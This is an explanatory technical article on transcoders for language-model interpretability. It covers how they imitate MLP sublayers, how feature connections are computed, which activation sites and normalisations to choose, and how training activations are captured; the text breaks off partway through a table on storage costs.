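# Transcoders for language models: how they are trained and how they are evaluated

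## What a transcoder is

A transcoder is a neural network that researchers train to imitate one component of a language model, usually an MLP sublayer. It is wide, meaning it has many more hidden units than input dimensions, and sparsely active, meaning only a few of those units are above zero on any piece of text. Researchers hope that people can follow these few active units, even though nobody can follow the original component. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts whose function people can understand. They grew out of sparse autoencoders, which have the same shape but a different training target.

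### Transformers and their MLP sublayers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (its embedding). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in nearly all current models each layer holds two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: several attention heads each take a weighted sum over the current token and the ones before it. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each token position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. With x_pre for the stream before a layer and x_mid for the stream between its two sublayers, one layer does this:

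x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Some models depart slightly from this pattern. For example, the open Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, compute both sublayers in parallel from x_pre. In either arrangement, the sublayers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. The later analysis of connections between features depends on this.

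A plain MLP sublayer has one hidden layer:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are bias vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The hidden units, the entries of σ(W_in x + b_in), are the neurons. Many recent models use a gated MLP sublayer instead:

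MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each neuron's activation is the product of a gate, σ(W_gate x), and a second linear function of the same input. A transcoder can imitate either kind of sublayer because its training uses only the sublayer's input and output. But a standard transcoder's units don't perform this kind of multiplication, so it has to approximate the products in a gated sublayer.

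### Neurons, polysemanticity and features

Many neurons in an MLP sublayer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to interpret the sublayer neuron by neuron, because the texts that strongly activate a neuron often have nothing in common. If a neuron fires on both legal text and Hebrew script, its activation does little to explain why the model did what it did.

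The usual explanation is superposition. A model benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A direction is a vector, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation points that way. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but when n is large, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly and so interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable if few of the concepts are present at once. On this account, a single neuron seems to respond to unrelated concepts because it takes part in many directions. Researchers still dispute how bad neurons are as units, and some have found circuits of neurons about as compact as circuits of learned features.

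If concepts are directions in a model's activation space, one can try to recover them by training a second network on the model's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), extracting many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In an SAE or a transcoder, a feature is one hidden unit with an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the unit activates, and a decoder vector, which the unit adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

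### The same equations with a different target

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give both networks the same equations. The difference is what the output has to match.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | an activation x | the MLP sublayer's input x |
| Feature activations | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) |
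| Output | SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec | TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec |
| Training target | x | MLP(x) |
| Loss | ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ | ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ |

Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder vector, and each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder vector. If the residual stream has d_model dimensions and the transcoder has d_features features, W_enc is a d_features × d_model matrix and W_dec is d_model × d_features. The number of features, called the transcoder's width, is usually far greater than d_model.

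The change of target alters what a feature means. An SAE's encoder and decoder vectors both describe the activation at one point in the model, so a feature describes something that activation contains. A transcoder's encoder vector lies in the input space of the MLP sublayer and its decoder vector lies in the output space, so the two need not resemble each other. A transcoder feature is closer to a rule that adds the decoder vector to the residual stream when the input's component along the encoder vector exceeds a threshold.

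The loss has two terms. The squared error, ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the MLP's output and the transcoder's imitation of it. The L1 penalty, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the feature activations, and its weight λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Without the penalty, a wide transcoder could use thousands of features on every token, which would make it no easier to interpret than the original neurons.

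Researchers want to keep the number of active features small. L0 measures this as the mean number of features above zero per token, taken over a large body of text. If three tokens activate one, four and one features, L0 is 2. The count makes a poor training penalty because it changes in jumps and so has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 norm serves as a differentiable approximation, though later transcoders often control sparsity in other ways.

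### One forward pass by hand

A transcoder with two input dimensions and three features is small enough to compute on paper. Let the input be x = (2, 1).

| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Dot product with x, plus bias | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |

Only feature 1 fires, at strength 1. Features 2 and 3 contribute nothing, whatever their decoder vectors are. Feature 1 has the decoder vector (0, 3), and the output bias is (0.5, 0), so the transcoder's output is

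TC(x) = 1 × (0, 3) + (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 3)

Suppose the real MLP sublayer produces (0.4, 2.8) on this input. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. One feature is active at strength 1, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 and the loss is 0.15. The L1 norm equals the number of active features on this token only because the active feature has strength 1. If feature 1 had fired at strength 5, the L1 norm would be 5 and the count would still be 1.

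As a side effect, an L1 penalty shrinks every active feature's activation slightly below the value that minimises the squared error, and a larger λ shrinks it more. In the example, with everything else fixed, that value is 2.8 / 3, or about 0.933, and the penalty lowers the best activation to about 0.928.

### Why imitate a component at all

An SAE trained on an MLP sublayer's output can show what that output contains. Circuit analysis, the search for the small set of parts and connections behind a given behaviour, also requires working out how the MLP produced that output. Even with a second SAE on the MLP's input, it is hard to tell which input features cause a given output feature, because the path between them runs through the neurons. Each SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the connection between two interpretable features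 can pass through thousands of steps that have no clear meaning.

There are shortcuts for a single input. In causal patching, a researcher changes the earlier feature and watches what happens to the later one. Another method multiplies the earlier feature's activation z by the gradient of the later feature z′ with respect to it. With y for the output of the MLP sublayer, that attribution is

z × (∂z′/∂z) = z × (∂z′/∂y)(∂y/∂z)

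The last factor is the slope of the MLP sublayer, which changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues use surnames to illustrate the difficulty this causes. Patching on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experimenter still would not know whether English surnames also activate it in other sentences, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without the later one. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but doesn't explain what happens on any particular input.

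A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP sublayer in the analysis. It has one layer of features between its input and output, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature does a simple computation: it takes a dot product with the input, adds a bias, applies a ReLU and outputs a vector scaled by the result. However, the analysis now describes the transcoder, and it describes the language model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP accurately.

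### How one feature feeds another

Take feature i in the transcoder of one layer and feature j in the transcoder of a later layer, at the same token position. Write d_i for the decoder vector of feature i, e_j for the encoder vector of feature j, and b_j for its bias. If x′ is the residual stream that enters the later MLP sublayer, feature j has the activation

z_j = ReLU(e_j · x′ + b_j)

The stream x′ is a sum of earlier outputs, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The earlier MLP sublayer therefore adds exactly e_j · MLP(x) to what goes into the ReLU. If its transcoder is a good approximation, TC(x) can stand in for MLP(x), and TC(x) is itself a sum over features:

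e_j · MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i z_i(x) (d_i · e_j) + b_dec · e_j

The last term is a constant. The share of feature i is

contribution of i to j = z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor, the activation z_i(x), depends on the text. The second, the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every text. A researcher can compute it once for all pairs of features without running the language model.

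The small transcoder above makes this concrete. Its input (2, 1) is the residual stream, and adding its output (0.5, 3) gives (2.5, 4). Let a feature in the next layer have the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and the bias −2, and suppose that attention adds nothing in between. Its activation is 2.5 + 2 − 2 = 2.5, which splits up as follows:

- 2.5 from the stream as it stood before the MLP sublayer
- 0.5 from the transcoder's output bias
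- 1.5 from feature 1, which is its activation of 1 times the dot product of (0, 3) and (1, 0.5)
- −2 from the later feature's own bias

When feature 1 fires at strength 2, its contribution is 3. If a later feature has the encoder vector (1, 0), the dot product of that vector with (0, 3) is zero, so feature 1 never contributes to it directly.

The weight factor gives the effect that feature i would have on feature j per unit of activation if feature i fired. Two features can have a large dot product but never occur in the same context, in which case the connection exists in the weights but has no effect. The formula also covers only the direct path through the residual stream. Feature i may influence feature j through features in the layers between them, and an analysis has to trace those paths separately. Dunefsky and colleagues trace them backwards. They find the strongest contributors to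 a feature, then the strongest contributors to those, dropping the rest at each step, and merge the remaining paths into one graph.

By the same algebra, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows how much that token would directly increase the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, a language model of about 120 million parameters, the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. These are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames, so the researchers could identify the feature without looking at any text that activated it.

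They then tested this in what they call blind case studies, picking features in the ninth of GPT2-small's twelve layers and trying to work out their meaning from connections alone, with the text hidden. For one feature, they traced backwards from a token on which it fired and found first-layer features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Earlier tokens contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 and another for an opening parenthesis. A middle-layer feature also contributed, and its strongest weight connections came from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames. The researchers guessed that the original feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The text confirmed this when they uncovered it, as one top example was a semicolon between two references in parentheses. Dunefsky and colleagues concede that a few qualitative cases like this are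 weaker evidence than a systematic study would be.

### What the derivation assumes

Four conditions stand behind the formula, and each can fail.

**The transcoder approximates the MLP sublayer well.** In the small example, the real output (0.4, 2.8) contributes 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8 to the later feature, while the transcoder's output contributes 2.0. The formula attributes the whole 2.0 to feature 1 and the output bias, and the resulting graph does not show the discrepancy of 0.2. The size of such errors in practice has to be measured.

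**The target feature is active.** The contributions add up before the ReLU. If the later feature's bias were −5 instead of −2, the sum would be −0.5 and the ReLU would set the activation to zero, even though feature 1 would still contribute 1.5 to the sum.

**Attention patterns stay fixed.** This matters when feature i sits at an earlier token and reaches feature j through an attention head. A head multiplies the earlier token's vector by a matrix, W_OV, and weights the result by an attention score. The contribution then becomes

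score × z_i × (d_i · W_OVᵀ e_j)

The product in the last bracket still depends only on the weights, but the score depends on the text, and feature i may have helped determine it. If we treat the score as fixed, we can see what information the head carried but not why it attended to that token. Dunefsky and colleagues list this as one of their method's limitations.

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to each sublayer. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of its parts do not separate exactly. The usual remedy is to treat the factor at each token as a constant. The contributions then separate, each multiplied by a factor that varies from token to token.

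### Where the idea came from

Two groups had tried the idea before it had its present name. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, in *dictionary_learning*, a code repository for training SAEs, describe an experimental option called "MLP stretchers". The idea behind it is that a model's features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model. In their example, an MLP sublayer has 512 inputs, 1,024 neurons and 512 outputs, and a sparse network with 16,384 hidden units learns to produce the same output from the same input. This network is a transcoder, with 16 times as many hidden units as the MLP sublayer has neurons and 32 times as many as it has inputs. The results "seemed decent", but the developers did not pursue them. Marks and Mueller's *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, the post that announced the repository, already includes the option and credits the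 suggestion to Max Li. A post dated 21 December 2023 links to that announcement, so the stretchers probably came slightly before the better-known proposal from Anthropic.

That proposal is a short note headed "Predicting Future Activations" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a January collection of preliminary results that the company's interpretability team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. The team pointed out that a sparse network need not reproduce the activations it receives, and could predict activations from a later point in the transformer. They were experimenting with three versions:

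- from the MLP's hidden units before the nonlinearity to the same units after it
- from the residual stream before the MLP sublayer to the sublayer's final output
- from the residual stream before the attention sublayer to that sublayer's output, with a wide, sparse attention block in place of an MLP

The version that runs from the residual stream to the MLP sublayer's output is now called a transcoder. Both MLP versions produced interpretable features, but Anthropic could not yet say whether these were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE. The note already argued that this approach would be useful for studying circuits, because the sparse network's input weights combine directly with what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and its output weights with what later layers read from it.

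Dunefsky and colleagues credit both predecessors and describe the idea as proposed but unexplored. They trained transcoders on GPT2-small and on two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and compared the transcoders with SAEs. They also worked out the factorised connection and the tracing method built on it. Their transcoders use the plain ReLU form and the L1 loss given above. Later designs modify that form, for example by adding a linear path or by letting features write to several layers.

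## Choosing which activations count as input and output

Researchers often define a transcoder as a network that maps an MLP sublayer's input to its output, but this definition doesn't specify exactly which activations those are. In the code for one early write-up on GPT2-small, the transcoder's input was the vector that enters the whole sublayer, straight after normalisation, and its target was the vector that the sublayer adds to the residual stream. The write-up called these "pre-MLP activations" and "post-MLP activations", which one reader took to mean the values just before and just after GELU, the nonlinear function inside the sublayer. A network could also be trained on those values, but it would approximate only GELU.

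### The candidates in one layer

Much of the ambiguity comes from the normalisation of the residual stream before each sublayer. In the common version, RMSNorm, the rescaled vector is

norm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x)

where rms(x) is the square root of the mean of the squared entries, and the gain g is a trained vector with one entry per dimension. LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the mean of the entries and at the end adds a trained bias vector.

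Google's open model Gemma 3 4B makes a good example because it normalises a second time, after the MLP sublayer. The sizes below come from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In order of computation, one layer offers these vectors:

| Site | Formula | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the MLP sublayer | x_mid | 2,560 |
| Rescaled stream, before the gain | u = x_mid / rms(x_mid) | 2,560 |
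| Normalised input | n = g ⊙ u | 2,560 |
| Pre-activations | W_gate n and W_up n | 10,240 each |
| Hidden activations (the neurons) | h = σ(W_gate n) ⊙ W_up n | 10,240 |
| MLP output | m = W_down h | 2,560 |
| Output after the second normalisation | p = g′ ⊙ m / rms(m) | 2,560 |
| Residual stream after the addition | x_next = x_mid + p | 2,560 |

Most models have no second normalisation and add m to the stream directly.

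Six of the eight sites have vectors of the same size, so a training script will run without an error message using any of the six as input and any other as target, even if the choice is wrong. The loss will usually fall too, because activations at one of these sites can be partly predicted from those at another.

### Starting and stopping at the neurons

A transcoder can be trained within the MLP sublayer, with the pre-activations as input and the hidden activations as output. In a plain MLP sublayer, the true map between them is σ applied to each number separately, which can be understood without a second network. A transcoder could still help by regrouping the neurons into features, and Anthropic tried this version in its January 2024 note.

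We can still use such a transcoder to analyze connections. A feature's encoder vector e has one entry per neuron, but for a sublayer input n, e · (W_in n) equals (W_inᵀ e) · n, so W_inᵀ e is the matching direction in the sublayer's input space. W_out likewise maps the feature's decoder vector to a direction in the residual stream.

One practical drawback is that each feature needs encoder and decoder vectors with 10,240 entries instead of 2,560 in a model with Gemma 3 4B's dimensions. Another is that a gated sublayer has two sets of pre-activations to read. The training loss also counts equal errors in two neurons' activations equally, even if they affect the sublayer's output by very different amounts. For example, if one neuron's output column in W_out has length 10 and another's has length 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the first neuron's activation moves the output by 1, while the same error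 in the second moves it by 0.01.

### Reading before or after normalisation

A transcoder that reads x_mid has to reproduce the normalisation as well as the MLP sublayer. This is hard, as the small transcoder above, which left normalisation out, shows. On the input (2, 1), its first feature fires at strength 1 and the output is (0.5, 3). On (4, 2), the same feature fires at strength 3 and the output is (0.5, 9). RMSNorm maps both inputs to the same vector, about (1.26, 0.63) before the gain, so the real sublayer would give the same output both times. To match it, the transcoder would need further features only to cancel the growth of the first one. These features would describe the length of the residual stream and reveal little about the MLP.

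Using the normalised vector as input avoids this and is the usual choice. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which accompanies a collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, takes the input "just after the pre-MLP RMSNorm". The Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also take the MLP's input after normalisation and predict the MLP's output.

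This choice makes it harder to trace connections between layers, because each contribution is divided by rms(x_mid). Hanna and Ameisen hold this denominator constant, as is usual, which leaves out any effect a feature has by changing the denominator.

A transcoder that read x_mid directly would not need this assumption, because its encoder would take a dot product with the plain sum of earlier outputs. However, its learned features would then have to approximate the normalisation, which the usual choice keeps outside the transcoder as a known formula.

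### Predicting the residual stream after the MLP

The target matters even more than the input. A transcoder trained to predict x_next has to reproduce the residual stream from before the sublayer, which is a copy of the input, plus the sublayer's contribution.

Suppose the stream has length 100 at some token and the MLP sublayer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The target, which is their sum, has a squared length of 10,000 + 100 = 10,100. A network that copied its input and ignored the MLP would account for 99 per cent of this, so its error score would be misleadingly low.

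A standard transcoder has no direct path from input to output, so if its target is the residual stream after the MLP sublayer, it must rebuild the whole stream from its few active features. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 10,000 and the MLP sublayer's output has a squared length of 100. If the rebuilt stream misses 5 per cent of the stream's squared length, the error is 500, five times the squared length of the MLP output. Training reduces the largest errors first, so most features would describe the stream. The result would be close to an ordinary SAE on the residual stream, with a small correction for the MLP.

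The appendix to *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes transcoders that read the residual stream before the MLP block and reconstruct "the residual stream after the MLP's computation". The researchers wanted to detect faulty steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained one transcoder per layer, with 131,072 features of which 128 may be active at a time. For each reasoning step, they used the transcoders to build a graph of which features influenced which, and then trained a classifier on the graph's structure.

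In the main text, however, Zhao and colleagues state the training aim as f(x) ≈ MLP(x), the ordinary target, and they replace each MLP module with its transcoder. If the transcoder had predicted x_next, they would have had to replace the residual addition too, because otherwise the layer would add the incoming residual stream to an output that already contained it.

The appendix also gives the MLP's hidden dimension as 4,096, but that is the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, and the model's MLP sublayers have 14,336 neurons. Since the wording is imprecise there, it may also be imprecise about the target, and the ordinary target fits the rest of the method better. Anyone who reuses these transcoders can check by running them on some text and seeing whether their outputs are closer to m or to x_next.

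The answer affects how to interpret the results more than whether they hold. Whatever the transcoders predict, the classifier scored 92.47 at telling faulty arithmetic steps from correct ones, where 50 is chance, and the best competing method scored 76.45. The classifier's inputs include the number of active features in each layer. With the ordinary target, this number reflects what the MLP sublayers computed. With x_next as the target, many of the active features would only carry earlier content forward, so the number would largely reflect how much the residual stream contained.

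The same problem affects the connections between features. With the ordinary target, a feature in layer 3 can contribute directly to a feature in layer 10, because the residual stream carries its decoder vector past the sublayers in between. If every transcoder reconstructed the residual stream, that content would have to pass through features in layers 4 to 9, each of which would appear in the graph as a separate step. A researcher might then think these features were computing something when they were only copying it.

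### Layers that run attention and the MLP in parallel

Because the Pythia models compute both sublayers from x_pre, they have no x_mid in the sense used so far:

x_next = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier positions) + MLP(x_pre)

A researcher who reuses a script written for GPT2-small might capture the residual stream after the attention output is added, which would give the transcoder information that the MLP sublayer never received. Training could still go well, because the attention output is related to x_pre. But some features might then respond to content that reached the token through the same layer's attention, and a circuit built on those features would wrongly show the MLP using that content.

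A residual-to-residual target is worse in a parallel layer because the difference between x_next and x_pre includes the attention output, which depends on earlier tokens. The transcoder takes input from one token position at a time, so it can at best approximate the attention output.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained their Pythia transcoders on "MLP-in and MLP-out" activations. These are the input and output of the MLP sublayer itself, so they are the correct sites whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. The arrangement still affects which connections are possible. In GPT2-small, an attention head in layer 5 can influence a transcoder feature in the same layer, but in Pythia the head's output can't reach an MLP sublayer until layer 6.

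### A second normalisation after the MLP

Llama and Qwen models normalise only before each sublayer. Gemma 3 also normalises afterwards, so the transcoder's output can be defined as either m, which the MLP produces, or p, the normalised version of m that the layer adds to the residual stream.

If the target is p, the transcoder must reproduce the second normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on all the neurons. For example, in a sublayer with a two-dimensional output and a gain g′ of 1, if a single neuron writes (3, 0), the normalisation turns this into about (1.41, 0). If another neuron adds (0, 3), the output is (3, 3), which the normalisation turns into (1, 1). The first neuron writes the same vector in both cases, but its contribution to the result falls from 1.41 to 1. A transcoder with one feature for each neuron can't reproduce this, because its features add up independently.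 It has to accept some error or use extra features for combinations of neurons.

If the target is m, the contributions do add up, and the model's own normalisation follows the transcoder. But that step can magnify errors in direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the resulting error was larger than the variance of the target, so always predicting the target's average would have been more accurate. They suspect the second normalisation caused this, and the geometry makes that plausible. Normalisation rescales a weakened output to roughly its usual length whatever its direction, and two vectors of equal length more than 60 degrees apart differ by more than that length. Applying a trained linear map to the weakened output corrected much of the problem.

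The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 predict p, according to Shabalin and Piotrowski. The technical paper defines the target as "the MLP's output", which could mean either m or p. The difference affects where to apply an intervention on a feature. Hanna and Ameisen change feature activations from z to z′ and add W_dec (z′ − z) to the MLP's output, which is m for Qwen-3. For a Gemma 3 transcoder that predicts p, the change has to be added after the second normalisation, which would otherwise rescale it.

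The choice of output also matters when comparing features with neurons. A neuron's column of W_down lies in the space of m, while the decoder vector of a Gemma Scope 2 feature lies in the space of p, where the gain has rescaled each dimension. For example, if a neuron writes (1, 3) and the gain is (6, 0.5), a feature that copied the neuron perfectly would have a decoder vector along (6, 1.5). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.54, well below the 0.7 that Shabalin and Piotrowski often require to count a feature and a neuron as a match. Dividing (6, 1.5) by the gain entry by entry gives back (1, 3) and raises the similarity to 1.

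They make this correction throughout. Gemma stores the gain minus 1 as w, so they divide by 1 + w. In many layers, a few neurons or features point along the gain vector. Without the correction, these dominated the researchers' comparison of how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input.

### Folding the gain into the weights

Even two copies of the same model can have different vectors at the same site. The MLP sublayer multiplies its normalised input by a weight matrix, and the gain can move into that matrix without changing the result:

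W_gate (g ⊙ u) = (W_gate diag(g)) u

Here diag(g) is the matrix with the entries of g on its diagonal. Interpretability software often makes this change, called folding, when it loads a model, because it leaves fewer separate parts to analyse. Folding doesn't change the model's predictions, but the vector that enters the MLP sublayer is now u instead of n.

A transcoder's encoder weights only work with the vector they were trained on. Take the residual stream (2, 1) again, so that u is about (1.26, 0.63), and let the gain be (0.5, 3), which makes n about (0.63, 1.90). The three features of the small transcoder respond as follows:

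| Feature | Encoder vector and bias | Activation on u | Activation on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), −1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1), −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1), 0 | 0 | 1.26 |

Feature 1 fires in the folded model and feature 3 fires in the original, although both models are processing the same token and will predict the same next word. A researcher who trained a transcoder on the folded model and then ran it on the original would get the wrong features and the wrong output. The size of the error depends on how uneven the gain is. If all the gain's entries were close to 1, the error would be small and easy to miss.

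Dividing each encoder vector entry by entry by g fixes the problem. Because (e / g) · n = e · u, the converted transcoder computes the same activations from n as the original did from u. Folding also moves LayerNorm's bias vector into the neighbouring weights, so the transcoder's encoder biases need a matching correction. The neurons' input weights change too, so comparisons between features and neurons must account for folding.

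The gain of Gemma 3's second normalisation cannot be folded into W_down in the same way. The model computes rms(m) before it applies the gain, so scaling W_down would also change this denominator. Folding works only in an analysis that holds the denominator constant.

### What the documentation specifies

Google released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B before those for Gemma 3. The model card, *gemma scope 2b pt transcoders*, describes them as reconstructing the output of the MLP sublayers "from the input to the MLP sublayers". That wording fits x_mid, u and n equally well, so it doesn't identify which one is the transcoders' input.

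A longer copy of *gemma scope 2b pt transcoders* on a mirror site quotes the original Gemma Scope paper to clarify the normalisation. The Gemma Scope researchers folded the gain into the MLP's input matrices and then trained on activations "just after the pre-MLP RMSNorm", so the input is u. Without the sentence about folding, that phrase would more naturally mean n. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* uses the same phrase for Gemma 3.

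Gemma 2 also normalises after the MLP sublayer, so the target has to be specified with the same care. The longer card gives the layer's update as the stream after attention plus a term called mlp_output. Read literally, mlp_output would be the vector after the post-MLP normalisation, because that is what a Gemma 2 layer adds to the stream.

Software documentation can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming hook points, the labelled places in a model's forward pass where a program can read or overwrite an activation. For layer 6, OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, a page on configuring a training library, uses `blocks.6.ln2.hook_normalized` as the input and `blocks.6.hook_mlp_out` as the target, where `ln2` is the normalisation before the MLP sublayer. These names make clear that neither the input nor the target is the residual stream, although "normalized" alone does not show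 whether the input is read before or after the gain is applied.

The library doesn't restrict the choice to those two sites. OpenMOSS defines a transcoder as any configuration with different input and output hook points, so a network that reads x_mid and predicts x_next would qualify.

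## Capturing the activations from a running model

A language model normally discards its intermediate vectors after the next computation uses them. To train a transcoder, researchers have to copy two of these vectors, the MLP sublayer's input and output, at each of millions or billions of tokens. A mistake in the copying, like choosing the wrong site, rarely causes an error message.

### How a hook reads one pair

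A hook is a function that the software calls at a chosen place in the model's forward pass, the computation that leads from tokens to predictions. PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, organises a model as a tree of modules, and each MLP sublayer is usually one module. A forward hook on that module receives both its input and its output, so one hook is enough to capture a pair:

1. The researcher loads the model, switches off gradient tracking and any random training behaviour such as dropout, and attaches the hook to one layer's MLP module.
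2. The program feeds in some text, for example 32 sequences of 128 tokens.
3. The earlier layers run as usual. When the MLP module finishes, PyTorch passes its input and output to the hook. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each is a block of 32 × 128 × 4,096 numbers.
4. The hook copies both blocks into memory and returns nothing, and the model carries on unchanged.
5. The program can stop the pass here, because later layers have no effect on this pair, or let it run on to hooks in those layers.

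The hook should copy the activations. If it only keeps a reference, and the model's code later adds to them in place, the stored values change too.

A hook can also return a block of numbers, which PyTorch then uses in place of the module's output. Researchers use this to intervene on a model, and one of the checks below relies on it.

### From one forward pass to a training batch

A transcoder processes one token at a time, so the program flattens each block into a list of vectors. The 32 × 128 tokens become 4,096 rows of inputs and 4,096 rows of outputs, and matching rows must come from the same token. The program then removes unwanted rows, using the same mask on both lists, and shuffles them in the same order. If it shuffled the lists separately, each input would have a random token's output as its target, and the transcoder could do no better than predict the average output.

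Padding accounts for many of the unwanted rows. Sequences in one batch need equal length, so the software fills up short ones with a meaningless token. If sequences of 128 positions hold 80 real tokens on average, 37.5 per cent of the captured vectors come from padding, and the transcoder will use features to represent them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes truncating or padding every sequence to 128 tokens and training on the vectors at all 128 positions, which as written includes the padding. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, also pad to 128 but exclude the padded positions. Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, avoided padding when they trained an early transcoder on GPT2-small. They kept the first 256 tokens of each sequence and dropped shorter sequences,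 which biases the data towards long documents.

Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have related activations. Without it, a batch of 4,096 vectors would cover only 32 sequences. Shuffling an entire dataset of many terabytes is slow, so researchers usually shuffle within a buffer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled in groups of about a million vectors, each mixing about a thousand sequences of 1,024 tokens. The researchers suspected that a perfect shuffle would bring little improvement but did not test this.

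The last step before training is often to rescale the vectors. Typical lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a sparsity penalty that suits one layer would be far too strong or too weak in another. Lieberum and colleagues divided all vectors by one fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. A transcoder may need two such numbers, a for inputs and b for targets. After training, the researcher can build them into the weights so that the transcoder works on the model's own vectors:

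W_enc → W_enc / a, W_dec → b W_dec, b_dec → b b_dec

The encoder bias stays the same. Anyone who loads a transcoder without this conversion, and without knowing a and b, will get the wrong features.

### Tools for reading activations

Several tools offer hooks or build on them. They differ mainly in whose model code they run and how the user chooses which activations to capture.

| Tool | Model code | How the user picks a site |
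|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | The original | By module |
| TransformerLens | Traditionally its own version of each model | By hook name, such as `blocks.6.hook_mlp_out` |
| NNsight | The original, in a wrapper | By module, inside a block of tracing code |
| SAELens | Usually TransformerLens | By hook name |
| sparsify | The original | By module, with an option to predict a module's output from its input |
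| Language-Model-SAEs | A model with TransformerLens-style hooks | By two hook names, one for the input and one for the target |

PyTorch hooks work on any model written in ordinary PyTorch, but they only give access to a module's inputs and outputs. In the usual code for Llama models, no module outputs the neurons' activations, but a hook can read them as the input to W_down, which is itself a module. To read a value that is not the input or output of any module, the researcher has to edit the model's code. NNsight works with the same modules but lets the user read and edit activations with ordinary code. It can also send that code to a remote server that hosts a model too large for the user's own machine.

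TransformerLens places a named hook at nearly every intermediate value, and a single call can return all of them. However, its version of a model may compute different intermediate values from the original. By default it folds the normalisation gain, and in models with LayerNorm it also removes the mean from everything written to the residual stream. Neither change affects the predictions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* treats the output of module `gpt_neox.layers[3]` in Pythia-70M as equivalent to TransformerLens's `blocks.3.hook_resid_post`. Both names refer to the same site, but with the default settings the vectors differ by their mean. A transcoder trained through one tool may therefore need converting before it works in another.

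SAELens, EleutherAI's sparsify and OpenMOSS's Language-Model-SAEs are training libraries, so the user describes the site in a configuration and the library captures the activations. Separate hook names for the input and output, as in Language-Model-SAEs, give more freedom than pairing one module's input with its output. In Gemma 3, for example, the MLP module returns m, and the normalised output p comes from the next module. Separate names also allow more mistakes, because the layer numbers have to match. In OpenMOSS's example configuration, the same layer number has to appear in both hook names and in the setting that chooses which MLP's weights to start training from.

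### Storing the activations or recomputing them

The captured vectors take up far more space than the text they come from. Llama 3.1 8B, for which Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder at every layer, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At two bytes per number, storage comes to:

| What is stored | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
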